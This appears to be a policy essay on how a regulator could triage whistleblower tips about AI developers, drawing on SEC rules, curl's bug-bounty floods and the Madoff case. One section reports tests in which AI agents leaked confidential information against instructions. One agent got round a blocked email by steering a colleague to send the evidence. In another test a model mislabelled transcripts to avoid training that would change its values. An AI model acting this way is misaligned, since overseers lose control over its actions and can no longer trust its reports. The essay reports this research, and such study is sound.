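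In 2025, as part of its court battle with Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI suggested that the groups had some connection to Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits said the demands were too broad and looked like intimidation. Johnston said the Midas Project's subpoena covered its communications with journalists, among others, according to The Decoder.

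OpenAI had some reason to ask who funded the groups. Congress requires drug petitioners to disclose who funds them. Kwon said that the advocacy group Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, and that the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said that the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", as The Decoder reported. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that OpenAI seemed to struggle to believe that his colleagues simply cared about the issue.

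The answer could affect how closely an official checks a group's claims, but the official would still have to check them. A correct reading of OpenAI's safety framework would still be correct if Musk had funded the group. The demand was also hard on its targets, whatever the answer. Encode had three full-time employees, and *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, quotes a statement that calls the episode the most stressful period of the writer's professional life. An insider who saw this might hesitate to confide in such a group, for fear that a later subpoena would cover her messages.

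In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute that is harder to judge. The researchers said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

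Balesni and Korbak had both helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said he had never shared the company's intellectual property.

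OpenAI may be right that the researchers broke its rules, and it may have a good reason not to publish the details, which could concern confidential material or other employees. But a vague charge of mishandling information is easy to bring against anyone whose job is to share information with outsiders, and without a specific claim, the researchers have nothing specific to rebut. Even an accurate warning to METR might not have been protected under SB 53, because METR isn't among the recipients listed in that law.

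The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging it to keep working with outside evaluators. Although their motives and conduct were in dispute, the company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The three also warned that the dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking up. That could happen even if OpenAI's reasons were sound, because the colleagues don't know what those reasons were.

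Ordinary records could settle some of this. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to that inbox for work and later couldn't get the IT department to revoke it. If she asked in writing, the request should still exist. The mail system's logs may also show what she opened and when.

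## What changes when AI writes the tips?

Until recently, a long and detailed accusation was some evidence that the sender knew something, because few people with only an idle suspicion would spend a weekend writing fifteen pages of dates, documents and legal references. A language model can now write those pages in minutes, but an official still has to read and check them.

Without AI, an engineer who falsely claims that his old employer skipped its biological-weapons tests might have sent one angry paragraph. With a chatbot, he can send a report that quotes SB 53 and lists every test the company promised in its safety framework. The citations may all be correct, but they add no support for his claim that nobody ran the tests.

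Suppose a detailed report used to take 20 hours to write, and the sender values his time at $100 an hour. If he risks nothing else and the reward is $20 million, the report is worth writing only if its chance of success is better than 1 in 10,000. If AI cuts the work to 20 minutes, that threshold falls to 1 in 600,000. For an insider who also stands to lose $300,000 in earnings, the same time saving reduces the total cost by less than 1 percent. Faster drafting should therefore attract mostly people with little at stake.

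AI will also help some honest insiders. A technician who struggles with written English can use it to produce a clear account, and an AI rewrite may remove phrases that colleagues would recognise. But if she pastes training records into a commercial chatbot, she gives them to another company, and the federal trade-secret immunity probably doesn't cover that. If she uses her own employer's model, the draft may end up in the employer's logs.

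### Longer complaints

Lawyers who defend companies against False Claims Act suits say they already see the difference. *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026), a June Law360 article, quotes Scott Marrah of Reed Smith as saying that what used to be a paragraph now runs to 10 or 20 pages with citations. Joe Whitley of Womble Bond Dickinson said these documents are harder to go through and take longer to rebut.

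These are the impressions of lawyers who represent the accused, and nobody in the article had counted pages or hours. Marrah's comparison is probably inexact, because courts required detailed fraud allegations long before chatbots existed. The lawyers were also talking mainly about data miners, not insiders.

### What happened to curl

Software security offers better measurements. Many companies and projects run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws, and someone checks each report against the code.

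One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, leads the small team that maintains it. During 2025, its bounty program received a flood of junk reports written with AI. Stenberg described several remedies he had tried in a 2026 talk, reported by the Linux news site LWN. He made senders declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He also tried public shaming, which helped a little, and banning offenders, who could open new accounts the next day.

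The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. When it returned in March to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had briefly left, it still paid no rewards, and the junk reports had stopped. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the team was confirming 15 to 16 percent of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Almost every report showed signs of AI use, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

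By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). If the share of reports confirmed as real had not changed, the team had four to five times as many vulnerabilities to handle. For each one, someone had to verify the claim, judge how serious it was, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. This work took up almost all of Stenberg's working days, and his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

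In July the project then accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. Since 26 October it has asked people to file less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg described the change as a way to survive an "avalanche" of reports. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In April Stenberg had predicted closer to 50 for the whole year.

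### Did the reports improve because the models did?

Curl's experience alone can't settle this, because the project stopped paying just before the junk disappeared. Ending the payments may have driven away the people who sent the junk. But it can't easily explain the sharp rise in the number of real vulnerabilities, and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend.

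Figures from HackerOne also suggest that the tools have improved. The company received 46,947 reports in March 2026, 76 percent more than a year earlier, according to its co-founder Alex Rice (2026) in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*. About 25 percent were valid, the same share as before. If AI had mainly helped people send invalid reports, that share should have fallen.

The number of valid reports therefore rose from about 6,700 to about 11,700 a month, while the number of vulnerabilities that organisations fixed rose by only 19 percent. If organisations had been keeping up a year earlier, they would now be falling behind by about 3,800 reports a month. HackerOne (2026) used the same figures to launch a product for validating reports, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It also paused submissions to one of its programs, the Internet Bug Bounty, because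 reports arrived faster than projects could handle them, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026).

The improvement wasn't universal. In March 2026 the rival platform Bugcrowd said its queues had grown by more than 334 percent in three weeks, and that many of the new reports had little evidence and no sign that anyone had checked them. Some came from beginners running AI tools they didn't understand. It's also uncertain what share of reports are AI-assisted. According to *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports to the security company Wordfence whose senders said they had used AI rose from 16 percent in late November 2025 to about 66 percent the following spring. The true share was probably higher, given how quickly people who sent reports to curl stopped admitting they had used AI.

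A regulator could go through the same two stages, with a flood of junk reports and then one of accurate reports. The accurate reports would be harder to manage in one respect, because staff couldn't reduce their workload by getting better at spotting nonsense.

### True reports of small problems

AI tools also tend to exaggerate. In November 2026 a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

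| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no real security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong (the suggested fix would have created the flaw) | 1 |

An agency would put the substantiation rate for this batch at 11 percent if it counted only violations, and at 91 percent if it counted any real problem. The team had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, which lowers the 11 percent figure. Even so, ordinary bugs made up 80 percent of this batch, compared with about 43 percent of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

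AI-written tips about training rules could easily follow this pattern. Someone could ask a model to compare every sentence of a developer's safety framework with the developer's published safety reports. The model might find 45 discrepancies, most of them real, and call each one a violation of SB 53. An official would then have to work out which came from skipped safeguards and which from loose drafting.

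Rejecting such reports because an AI wrote them would be a mistake. In September the same Anthropic service had found one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. Under rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The report included a complete working demonstration, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours.

A regulator will rarely get evidence that conclusive. A maintainer can run a demonstration and watch the program fail, but an official can't find out whether someone skipped a test by rerunning the training project. The evidence is in the developer's records, and the official has to check them however well the tip is written. An AI-drafted tip could therefore take a regulator longer to check than an AI-drafted bug report has taken curl's maintainers.

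### When the AI reports its own suspicion

Companies increasingly give AI agents access to files and email, and an agent may try to report wrongdoing without anyone asking it to. Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 drew attention to this behavior. In *Claude 4 You*, thezvi recounts that the model might alert the authorities if testers told it to take initiative, gave it tools and asked it to fabricate data for a drug study.

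Anthropic explored the behaviour further in October 2025 with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test another in simulated situations. Models were given routine work at fictional organisations, such as summarising documents, with signs of wrongdoing hidden among the files. They were more likely to report wrongdoing if it was serious, if the organisation's leaders were complicit and if their instructions gave them freedom to act. But they sometimes tried to report conduct that the files explicitly described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm.

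Newer models rarely sent information outside the organisation in a harder test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed 13 models in simulated AI companies that were about to overstate how well a new model resisted misuse. The evidence of this was real within the simulation, and leaders had told the AI to drop the matter. The models sent confidential information outside without permission in 9 of 260 runs, and no model did so in more than 3 of its 20 runs.

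Neither test shows how often an AI's suspicions would be unfounded in a real company, because the testers decided what wrongdoing to plant. The figure of 9 in 260 isn't a forecast either, because Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would provoke bad behaviour.

In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 helped shape a report that someone else sent. After the system blocked Claude's email to outside auditors, Claude gave the evidence to a hesitant junior researcher, played by another AI. Claude told her which outside routes were open and helped her word an innocent-looking question to researchers at other companies, which she posted. A regulator that received such a message would see only the employee's name. Her belief might still be reasonable, since the simulated researcher had looked through the files herself, but an investigator would need to ask what she had seen and what the AI had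 told her.

Developers' policies now discourage AI systems from reporting on their own. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rulebook for model behaviour, is quoted by Lynch and colleagues as telling models not to act "as an enforcer of laws or morality", with whistleblowing as an example. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) considers a model that finds evidence of a massive fraud during a task. It advises the model to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than act alone, because the model may not know of an innocent explanation and someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it.

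Anthropic also warns that a model's errors can repeat across many conversations. This matters for triage because officials usually treat matching reports as corroboration. If 200 copies of one model read the same misleading dashboard and each reported an undeclared training run, the agency would receive 200 reports of the same mistake. The same thing could happen if employees asked the same chatbot to interpret the dashboard and then filed reports under their own names.

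### AI on the agency's side

An agency can also use AI to read tips. A model can group reports that describe the same event, even if they share no wording, which would help against copied AI text and people like the SEC's two mass filers. It can check some claims, such as whether a developer has published a safety framework, against public records in seconds. It can also rank the remaining tips so that staff read the most urgent first.

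HackerOne already uses an AI system, Hai, alongside human analysts to do the first classification of reports, remove duplicates and test whether findings are valid. Rice says the company could not process its current volume without Hai, but he gives no error rate.

Government agencies don't appear to have published error rates for such tools either. The nearest evidence is an anecdote from Marrah, a defence lawyer, which can't show how common errors are. He told Bantz that clients in a couple of recent investigations had received subpoenas based on AI analysis that lacked context. In one case, he said, the government had misread data that made his client look like an outlier. Officials accepted the explanation and the investigation seems to have ended, but the client still had to deal with the subpoena.

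Missed tips are harder to notice than mistaken subpoenas. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 tips, of which 100 are valuable, and its AI tool passes on 95 percent of the valuable ones and 10 percent of the rest. Staff then read 1,085 tips instead of 10,000 and miss five valuable ones. But if they checked the tool by reading a random 200 of the 8,915 rejected tips, they would have about a 10 percent chance of finding any of the five.

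A tool's judgement can also depend on what it is told about the consequences. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 86 percent of its calls. It did so in 17 percent when told that the opposite label would have that consequence. The transcripts involved values that Claude models tend to defend, and the effect was much smaller in other companies' models.

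An agency sorting tips about AI developers has particular reason to worry about this, because it may have to buy its sorting tool from one of them. It could ask the tool narrow questions, such as whether a tip names a specific training run, without saying what the answer will lead to. Stricter label definitions cut Mythos Preview's wrong answers to 7 percent, but it gave no usable label in most of the other calls.

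Asking a tool to judge the sender's motives would be riskier still. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared models' ratings with people's, using a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The models rated whistleblowers' motives more favorably than people did. The human ratings were impressions of a fictional character, so they may not be right either.

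### Writing to please the filter

Senders can learn what a filter accepts. Bugcrowd found that some security firms appeared to be sending it low-detail reports from many fake accounts. The firms seemed to be using the verdicts of Bugcrowd's staff as free expert feedback to train their own AI systems to tell valid findings from invalid ones.

This kind of learning needs quick, clear answers. A tipster who hears nothing from the SEC for years learns very little about how it screens tips. A tipster can learn more from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's replies or the monthly updates under SB 53. Honest insiders benefit from hearing back, but a persistent sender could use the same replies to improve the next batch of tips.

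If the filter favours tips that name a training job and its dates, AI-written tips will soon include them. Invented details would get past a filter that checks only the text, but they would fail once someone asked the developer for the matching log.

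## How can an agency deter and filter bad tips, and what does that cost?

Reading a tip closely rarely shows whether the sender is lying, so reward programs also set conditions that senders must meet. The SEC's program has most of the common conditions, and the False Claims Act adds another. Together, these conditions make lying a poor way to earn money, but they do much less about honest mistakes, and each turns away some people with good information.

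### From the sworn form to the courtroom

Suppose an engineer at a listed AI company believes that it lied to investors about a safety test. To be eligible for a reward, she must declare under penalty of perjury that her information is true to the best of her "knowledge and belief" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The SEC (2010) proposed this declaration to deter false submissions. If she is mistaken, she can still sign it truthfully, because she believes what she wrote. A manager who reports a real lapse to hurt his employer can also sign it truthfully, and he needn't sign at all if he doesn't want a reward. The declaration may also deter honest people who think they have to be certain before signing.

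If the engineer wants both a reward and anonymity, a lawyer has to send the tip for her. The SEC proposed that the lawyer certify that he had verified her identity. *Confidentiality of submissions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires her to reveal it to the SEC before she is paid. These checks make it hard for one person to claim rewards under several invented names, and a careful lawyer may also catch a mistake. But the lawyer requirement shuts out insiders who want both and can't find a lawyer. People with a grudge who don't want money can still write to the SEC anonymously without a lawyer.

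The program also limits who can be paid. Under the SEC's (2011) rules, lawyers, outside auditors, senior officials and compliance staff often can't collect a reward for what they learned in those roles. Otherwise a compliance officer could let a problem grow and then report it for a reward. Companies can't claim rewards either, and the SEC turned down a request to make campaign groups and unions eligible. Someone who works for a rival company can still claim as an individual.

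These limits are aimed at strategic tips, but they also discourage some of the people who know most. SB 53, by contrast, gives its widest protection to staff who assess and manage catastrophic risks. An AI reward program that copied the SEC's exclusions might refuse to pay those same people.

Some companies and lawyers wanted the SEC to recognise people as whistleblowers only if they reported a "probable", "likely" or "material" violation. The SEC required only a possible violation with a plausible link to securities law. It thought a higher standard would make it hard for staff to decide promptly who qualified, and it preferred to judge for itself which violations were important.

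The engineer gets paid only if her tip leads to a successful case. This condition is the main protection against invented violations, because they seldom end in a penalty. It doesn't discourage mistakes, since a person who is wrong loses only her time, apart from any retaliation by her employer. It also doesn't reward her if her tip causes the company to repair a safeguard before anyone breaks the law, because there is then no penalty for her to share.

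The penalty must also exceed $1 million. This threshold keeps the SEC from processing claims over minor violations, but someone who fabricates a tip can get around it by alleging a larger violation. The SEC has relaxed the rule twice. Since 2011 it has combined smaller cases that arise from the same facts, and the SEC's *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2020) extended rewards to some settlements in which prosecutors agree to drop or postpone charges.

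The 2020 rules also introduced the permanent bar for people who make three frivolous claims. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the SEC's whistleblower office tells a claimant when it considers one of the first three claims frivolous, and lets the claimant withdraw it. The first two people the SEC barred for frivolous claims, in September 2021, had each filed hundreds. But the bar covers reward claims, not tips, so it wouldn't stop the two people who have sent the SEC some 33,000 tips. A barred person also has no financial reason to report a real fraud later.

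Lawsuits need a different deterrent. If the government declines to take over a False Claims Act case and the relator loses, the judge can make the relator pay the defendant's legal fees, but only if the claim was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or brought mainly to harass. An ordinary mistake isn't enough. For example, the relators who sued Detroit over its bus punctuality figures lost on a point of law, but their claim was far from frivolous.

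A harsher rule that made every losing relator pay the defendant's fees would deter more mistaken suits, but it would also deter some that would probably succeed. Suppose a relator has a 60 percent chance of winning a $1 million share, and the defendant's fees would be $3 million. Without the rule, she expects to gain $600,000 before her own costs. With it, she expects to lose $600,000, so she won't sue even though she is probably right. A data miner could avoid paying by suing through a company with no assets.

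| Condition | False tips | Mistaken tips | True but strategic tips | Good tips it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration under penalty of perjury | Deters some | No effect | No effect | From people who think they must be certain |
| Lawyer for anonymous claimants | Deters some | Catches a few | Little effect | From people who can't find a lawyer |
| Limits on who can be paid | Little effect | Little effect | Deters some | From compliance and safety staff |
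| Payment only after a successful case | Deters most that are sent for money | Little effect | Little effect | Those that would prevent a violation |
| Minimum penalty | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | About serious lapses with small fines |
| Bar on frivolous claimants | Stops repeat claims for money | Stops repeat claims for money | No effect | Later true tips from barred people |
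| Fee-shifting for frivolous suits | Deters some | Deters only reckless ones | Deters some harassment | From relators with savings to lose |

The effects in the column for mistaken tips are the weakest because most of these conditions deter people who know they are lying, by threatening them with punishment or making a reward unlikely. Someone who believes her report expects to win the case and collect the reward.

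### Lawyers as a filter

Lawyers paid a share of the reward have the same reason to screen tips as to screen qui tam suits. Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, used public-records requests to find out how much the SEC and the CFTC depend on this screening. His data cover every successful whistleblower in both programs through 2020.

The SEC and the CFTC each made twice as many awards to people with lawyers as to people without, Platt wrote in a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog. People with lawyers received five times as much money from the SEC and 28 times as much from the CFTC. One firm's clients collected two-thirds of the CFTC's award money, and one firm's clients collected a fifth of the SEC's. Lawyers who had won awards before obtained much larger ones than first-timers did. About a quarter of the SEC's award money went to clients of lawyers who used to work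 there.

Platt concluded that the agencies had outsourced sorting tips to a small, unsupervised group of private lawyers. Some former SEC officials in this business have said publicly that they stay in close touch with the investigators on their clients' cases and learn confidential details. Some also tell clients to gather evidence in ways that would be illegal for the agency. Platt estimated that lawyers and other intermediaries had taken as much as $300 million by the end of 2020, enough to roughly quadruple the SEC's tip-sorting staff.

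Whistleblower Network News obtained the SEC records Platt had used, then published a rebuttal. It counted 64 law firms with successful clients and found that more than 80 percent of those firms had never employed a former SEC lawyer. It also found that 54 winners had no lawyer, more than the number represented by firms with SEC connections. It found no direct evidence of favouritism. The site campaigns for whistleblowers, and Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who represented it in the records request, makes his living from whistleblower cases.

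The two sets of figures are compatible. Platt identified 12 of the 64 firms (19 percent) as having former SEC staff, and those firms' clients could still have received a quarter of the money. But SEC staff do sort some tips themselves, as the 54 unrepresented winners show, so the statement in Platt's summary that they don't is too strong. His 2023 article, *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, is more careful, finding that represented tipsters "appear to" do better and calling the sorting "effectively privatized".

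Neither side can show how well lawyers filter tips, because both looked only at winners. Twice as many awards for people with lawyers would mean that their tips were 18 times as likely to succeed as other tips if lawyers sent a tenth of all tips, but no more likely if lawyers sent two-thirds. Whistleblower Network News points out that some winners hired a lawyer only after the SEC had opened an investigation. Platt's data would count them as represented, although no lawyer had screened their tips.

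As with qui tam firms, even a high success rate for lawyers' tips wouldn't prove that lawyers reject bad ones. Lawyers may also improve good tips by organising the evidence, which helps the agency. They might get a client's tip read by someone senior, but that only moves it ahead of others, and an insider who writes in alone may wait longer as a result.

Lawyers also charge for the service, typically 30 to 40 percent of the reward plus costs. In the earlier example, a researcher with $3 million to lose needed a reward of about $7.5 million to make reporting worthwhile. If her lawyer takes 40 percent, she needs about $12.5 million. The original $7.5 million would still be enough if the lawyer raised her chance of success from 40 to 67 percent.

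The larger problem for AI rules is that a lawyer paid a share of the reward selects tips by how much they might pay. Suppose a case costs the lawyer $200,000 in time and has a one-in-five chance of success, and he gets a third of any reward. He needs a possible reward of at least $3 million to break even, which means a penalty of about $15 million if the reward is 20 percent of the penalty. He would have to turn away a well-documented tip about a dangerous model if the likely fine was $1 million.

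### Reporting to the company first

Of the common filters, requiring insiders to report to their employer first is the best at catching honest mistakes. The tester who thinks nobody ran a biological-weapons test could learn from one conversation that a contractor had run a stricter one. An outside agency might need weeks to find that out. Internal reporting also sends complaints about pay or rude managers to people who can deal with them.

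Businesses pressed the SEC to make internal reporting compulsory in 2011. The SEC refused and offered incentives instead, in a final rule that two of its five commissioners voted against. The SEC can increase an insider's reward for using the company's internal reporting system and reduce it for interfering with that system. If the company investigates and passes its findings to the SEC, the insider gets credit for everything the company found.

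An insider who reports internally first also has 120 days to report to the SEC and keep her original reporting date. If she reports internally on 1 March and writes to the SEC by 29 June, the SEC treats her as having written on 1 March. The SEC had first proposed 90 days.

Most insiders seem to go to their employer first anyway. Iwasaki (2018), in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, collects three surveys:

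- In a study of lawsuits against drug companies, 18 of 22 employees had reported internally before suing.
- Among employees who brought qui tam suits between 2007 and 2010, 96 of 107 had done so.
- About 83 percent of the SEC's reward recipients who had worked for the accused company had either reported internally or understood that their superiors already knew.

These figures suggest that a legal requirement would change little for most insiders who go to the government. They don't measure how well internal reporting filters out mistakes, because the surveys leave out employees whose managers corrected their misunderstandings. The SEC later stopped publishing its figure.

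Some employers continue their misconduct after an employee reports it internally. A Pfizer employee complained internally that the company was marketing the drug Bextra for uses that the FDA had declined to approve over safety concerns. The company didn't stop, so he sued. Pfizer eventually paid $2.3 billion, and he received about $51.5 million. Patients were exposed to the illegal marketing for as long as his internal complaint went unanswered.

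A company can also use the warning to hide evidence. In Iwasaki's model, internal reporting prevents crime partly because he assumes an incorruptible compliance department. That assumption may be realistic if a junior engineer has skipped a test, but it is much less so if the chief executive ordered her to skip it. Buccirossi and colleagues opposed compulsory internal reporting for this reason. If internal reporting is voluntary, the insider can decide whether to trust her managers, whom she often knows better than any legislator does.

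### Madoff and the cost of a missed tip

Every filter rejects some true tips, and the SEC's handling of Bernard Madoff shows how much harm that can do. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. It collapsed in December 2008, when he confessed. The SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, testified that the agency had by then received six substantive complaints about Madoff over 16 years, at a hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010).

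Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst, sent versions of one of them in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last, entitled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. To explain them, he suggested that Madoff was either trading ahead of his customers' orders, which Markopolos thought unlikely, or running a Ponzi scheme, which he thought highly likely.

The SEC's Boston office took Markopolos seriously. Its head wrote directly to the head of the office in New York, where Madoff was based, and a couple of weeks later Boston checked that someone had the case. The New York investigators discounted the complaint almost at once because Markopolos was not an insider. International Business Times reports that they also held it against him that he was a competitor. He had mentioned a bounty, so they suspected that he was motivated by money.

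His complaint should have dispelled the suspicion that he cared mainly about the money. At the time, the SEC could have paid him a bounty only if Madoff was trading ahead of his customers. He did not call that the likely explanation, though someone who cared mainly about the money would have.

The investigators opened a case but spent most of it on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. None of the three lawyers named in press accounts of the report had experience investigating Ponzi schemes, and one was too junior to direct such an investigation.

 

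Kotz's staff searched about 3.7 million emails, interviewed 122 people and found that the SEC had investigated Madoff's business twice and examined it three times without checking his trades with an independent source. In one examination, SEC staff drafted a letter asking the securities dealers' association for his trading data, but never sent it because they thought the reply would take too long to read. The reply would have been very short, because Madoff was hardly trading for his clients. Kotz agreed with the committee's chairman that one letter or phone call would have exposed the fraud.

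Nobody at the SEC put the complaints together either. Two offices examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until he told one of them. Supervisors cared about how many examinations their staff finished, which discouraged staff from spending longer on one to pursue a doubt.

Senators put the fraud at $50 billion. That overstates what a check in 2005 could have saved, because some of the money was already gone and some was profit that had never existed. But spending $5,000 on each of 10,000 complaints as detailed as this one would have cost the SEC only $50 million, a thousandth of the senators' figure.

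Markopolos would have met all the formal conditions in the table, except perhaps the bar on people who keep sending the same complaint. He failed the staff's informal test because they wanted an employee with no interest in money. That was a mistake, and a rule that admitted only insiders would have required them to make it.

The SEC then changed how it handled tips. Khuzami and Walsh (2009), in *Testimony Concerning the SEC's Failure to Identify the Bernard L. Madoff Ponzi*, described a new Office of Market Intelligence to collect, rank and refer tips, and a requirement that examiners routinely verify assets with third parties. According to Ponzitracker's *SEC Unveils System Designed to Catch the Next Madoff*, each regional office had previously kept its own file of tips, which the other offices couldn't see. A shared database replaced those files in March 2011. The SEC's *Post-Madoff Reforms*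 (2009) says the agency had also asked Congress for wider powers to pay whistleblowers. Four years earlier, its investigators had distrusted Markopolos for mentioning a bounty.

### Penalties for lying

Anyone who knowingly lies to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. The SEC can also refuse to pay people who submit false information and bar them from future rewards. It seems to rarely use these powers. Its report for fiscal 2025 mentions no prosecution for a false tip, and the only bars it lists are for frivolous reward claims.

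Prosecutions for false tips are probably rare because they are hard to win and do little for the agency. A prosecutor has to prove that the sender knew the report was untrue, and the sender can usually say that he misunderstood what he saw. Staff drop most bad tips without finding out whether they were lies. Proving that a tip was a lie would take investigators away from tips that might be true, and putting an informant on trial could discourage other informants.

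Penalties play an important role in the formal models, but only if there is a realistic chance of punishment. In the earlier example, a liar whose report failed had a one-in-ten chance of a punishment as bad as losing $2 million, an expected cost of $200,000. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $2,000. A liar who knows this will worry much more about whether anyone believes him than about being punished.

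An honest insider may overestimate her chance of being prosecuted if her tip turns out to be wrong. If she puts that chance at 5 percent, the same punishment has an expected cost of $100,000 in her eyes. A penalty that agencies advertise but almost never use can therefore deter nervous honest people more than confident liars. There is little evidence on how many insiders stay silent for this reason. An agency could reduce the fear at no cost by stating on its form that an honest mistake is not a crime.

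Taking away a liar's protection against retaliation is a milder penalty that doesn't need a prosecutor. In 2011 several commenters asked the SEC to deny this protection to people who sent false or bad-faith reports. The SEC instead chose to require a reasonable belief, a test that a liar fails. The chip-smuggling bill would withdraw protection only for a knowing falsehood. Under either rule, the accused company has a reason to challenge the tipster's protection, so a liar is more likely to face this penalty than a criminal charge. But an honest insider may also have to defend her sincerity in court against an employer with far more money.

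### Which filters suit AI rules

The SEC's best protection against lies is that it pays only after a successful case, but this would work badly under a law like SB 53. The SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, and SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a single violation could never qualify. Without the threshold, an insider could receive at most $300,000. With a 40 percent chance of success, the expected reward is $120,000, which doesn't cover even the $300,000 in personal costs from the earlier example. Such a small reward would tempt hardly anyone to lie, but it would also persuade few researchers to risk their careers.

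A legislature that wanted to pay for AI tips could offer a fixed sum, regardless of the size of the fine, once investigators had confirmed a serious violation. The tip would still have to prove true, so liars would gain little. The money would have to come from the public budget, since small fines couldn't cover the rewards, and officials could pay an insider based on evidence that no court had tested. Allowing appeals to an independent panel would reduce that risk.

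The SEC's timetable is also too slow for AI. A model can go on sale within days of a tip, and its weights can't be recalled once published. An AI regulator should therefore accept an unsworn first message and ask for a sworn statement later, before it pays a reward or relies on the tip in court. It should encourage internal reporting without requiring it. An insider who expects a release on Friday shouldn't have to wait for her employer's answer, because the SEC's 120-day window would protect her claim to a reward but wouldn't delay the release.

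Requiring tipsters to have a lawyer makes little sense in a channel that pays no rewards, because there is no award from which to pay the lawyer. An anonymous online tool like the EU's fits better. Barring repeat senders is also risky, given that Markopolos wrote to the SEC about Madoff three times. Staff could instead group each person's tips and read them together, which would limit the work a mass filer creates without shutting out someone who is persistent and right.

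Honest mistakes remain, and they are likely to be common where the law depends on number formats and unpublished decisions. The reporting form could help by asking senders to separate what they saw from what they inferred, and to name a record that would prove them wrong. The engineer who suspects an undeclared training run might then realise that she has never seen the settings file. A technician without access to such records may have to leave that answer blank, so the agency should follow up with a question instead of rejecting the tip.

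## How much triage capacity would an AI regulator need?

A screening process that works well on 1,000 tips can fail on 3,000, even if the screeners' error rate does not rise. The staff an AI regulator needs therefore depends on both the number and mix of tips.

### Screening a bigger pile

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 tips, of which 50 are true. Its screeners pass 90 percent of the true tips and 10 percent of the rest to investigators. The investigators get 45 true tips and 95 untrue ones, so about 32 percent of the tips they get are true.

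If the volume triples and all the extra tips are bad, the same screen still passes 45 true tips but also 295 bad ones, so true tips fall to 13 percent of referrals. If investigators still have time for only 140 referrals and pick them at random, they will reach about 19 of the true tips instead of all 45.

To get back to 32 percent, the screeners would have to pass about 3 percent of bad tips instead of 10 percent. They could be stricter, but they would also drop more true tips. If the stricter screen caught only 70 percent of the true tips, the investigators would see 35 of them, more than 19 but fewer than 45. The screeners could avoid that loss by learning more about each tip before deciding, for instance by phoning the sender, but that takes staff time.

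### A staffing estimate

Every input in this estimate is an assumption. The agency receives 15,000 tips a year, about as many as the SEC received in fiscal 2025, excluding those from its two mass filers. Staff spend 30 minutes reading each tip, 10 hours looking more closely at one tip in ten, and 400 hours fully investigating one tip in a hundred. Each employee has 1,500 working hours a year, after holidays, training and meetings.

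| Stage | Tips | Hours per tip | Total hours | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 15,000 | 0.5 | 7,500 | 5 |
| Closer look | 1,500 | 10 | 15,000 | 10 |
| Full investigation | 150 | 400 | 60,000 | 40 |
| Total | | | 82,500 | 55 |

A channel open only to AI insiders would be much smaller. If it received 500 tips and the same shares of them advanced to each stage, it would need fewer than two people. But insiders should send better tips than the general public, so a larger share would deserve attention. If 40 percent got a closer look and 10 percent a full investigation, the channel would need about 15 people, 13 of them investigators.

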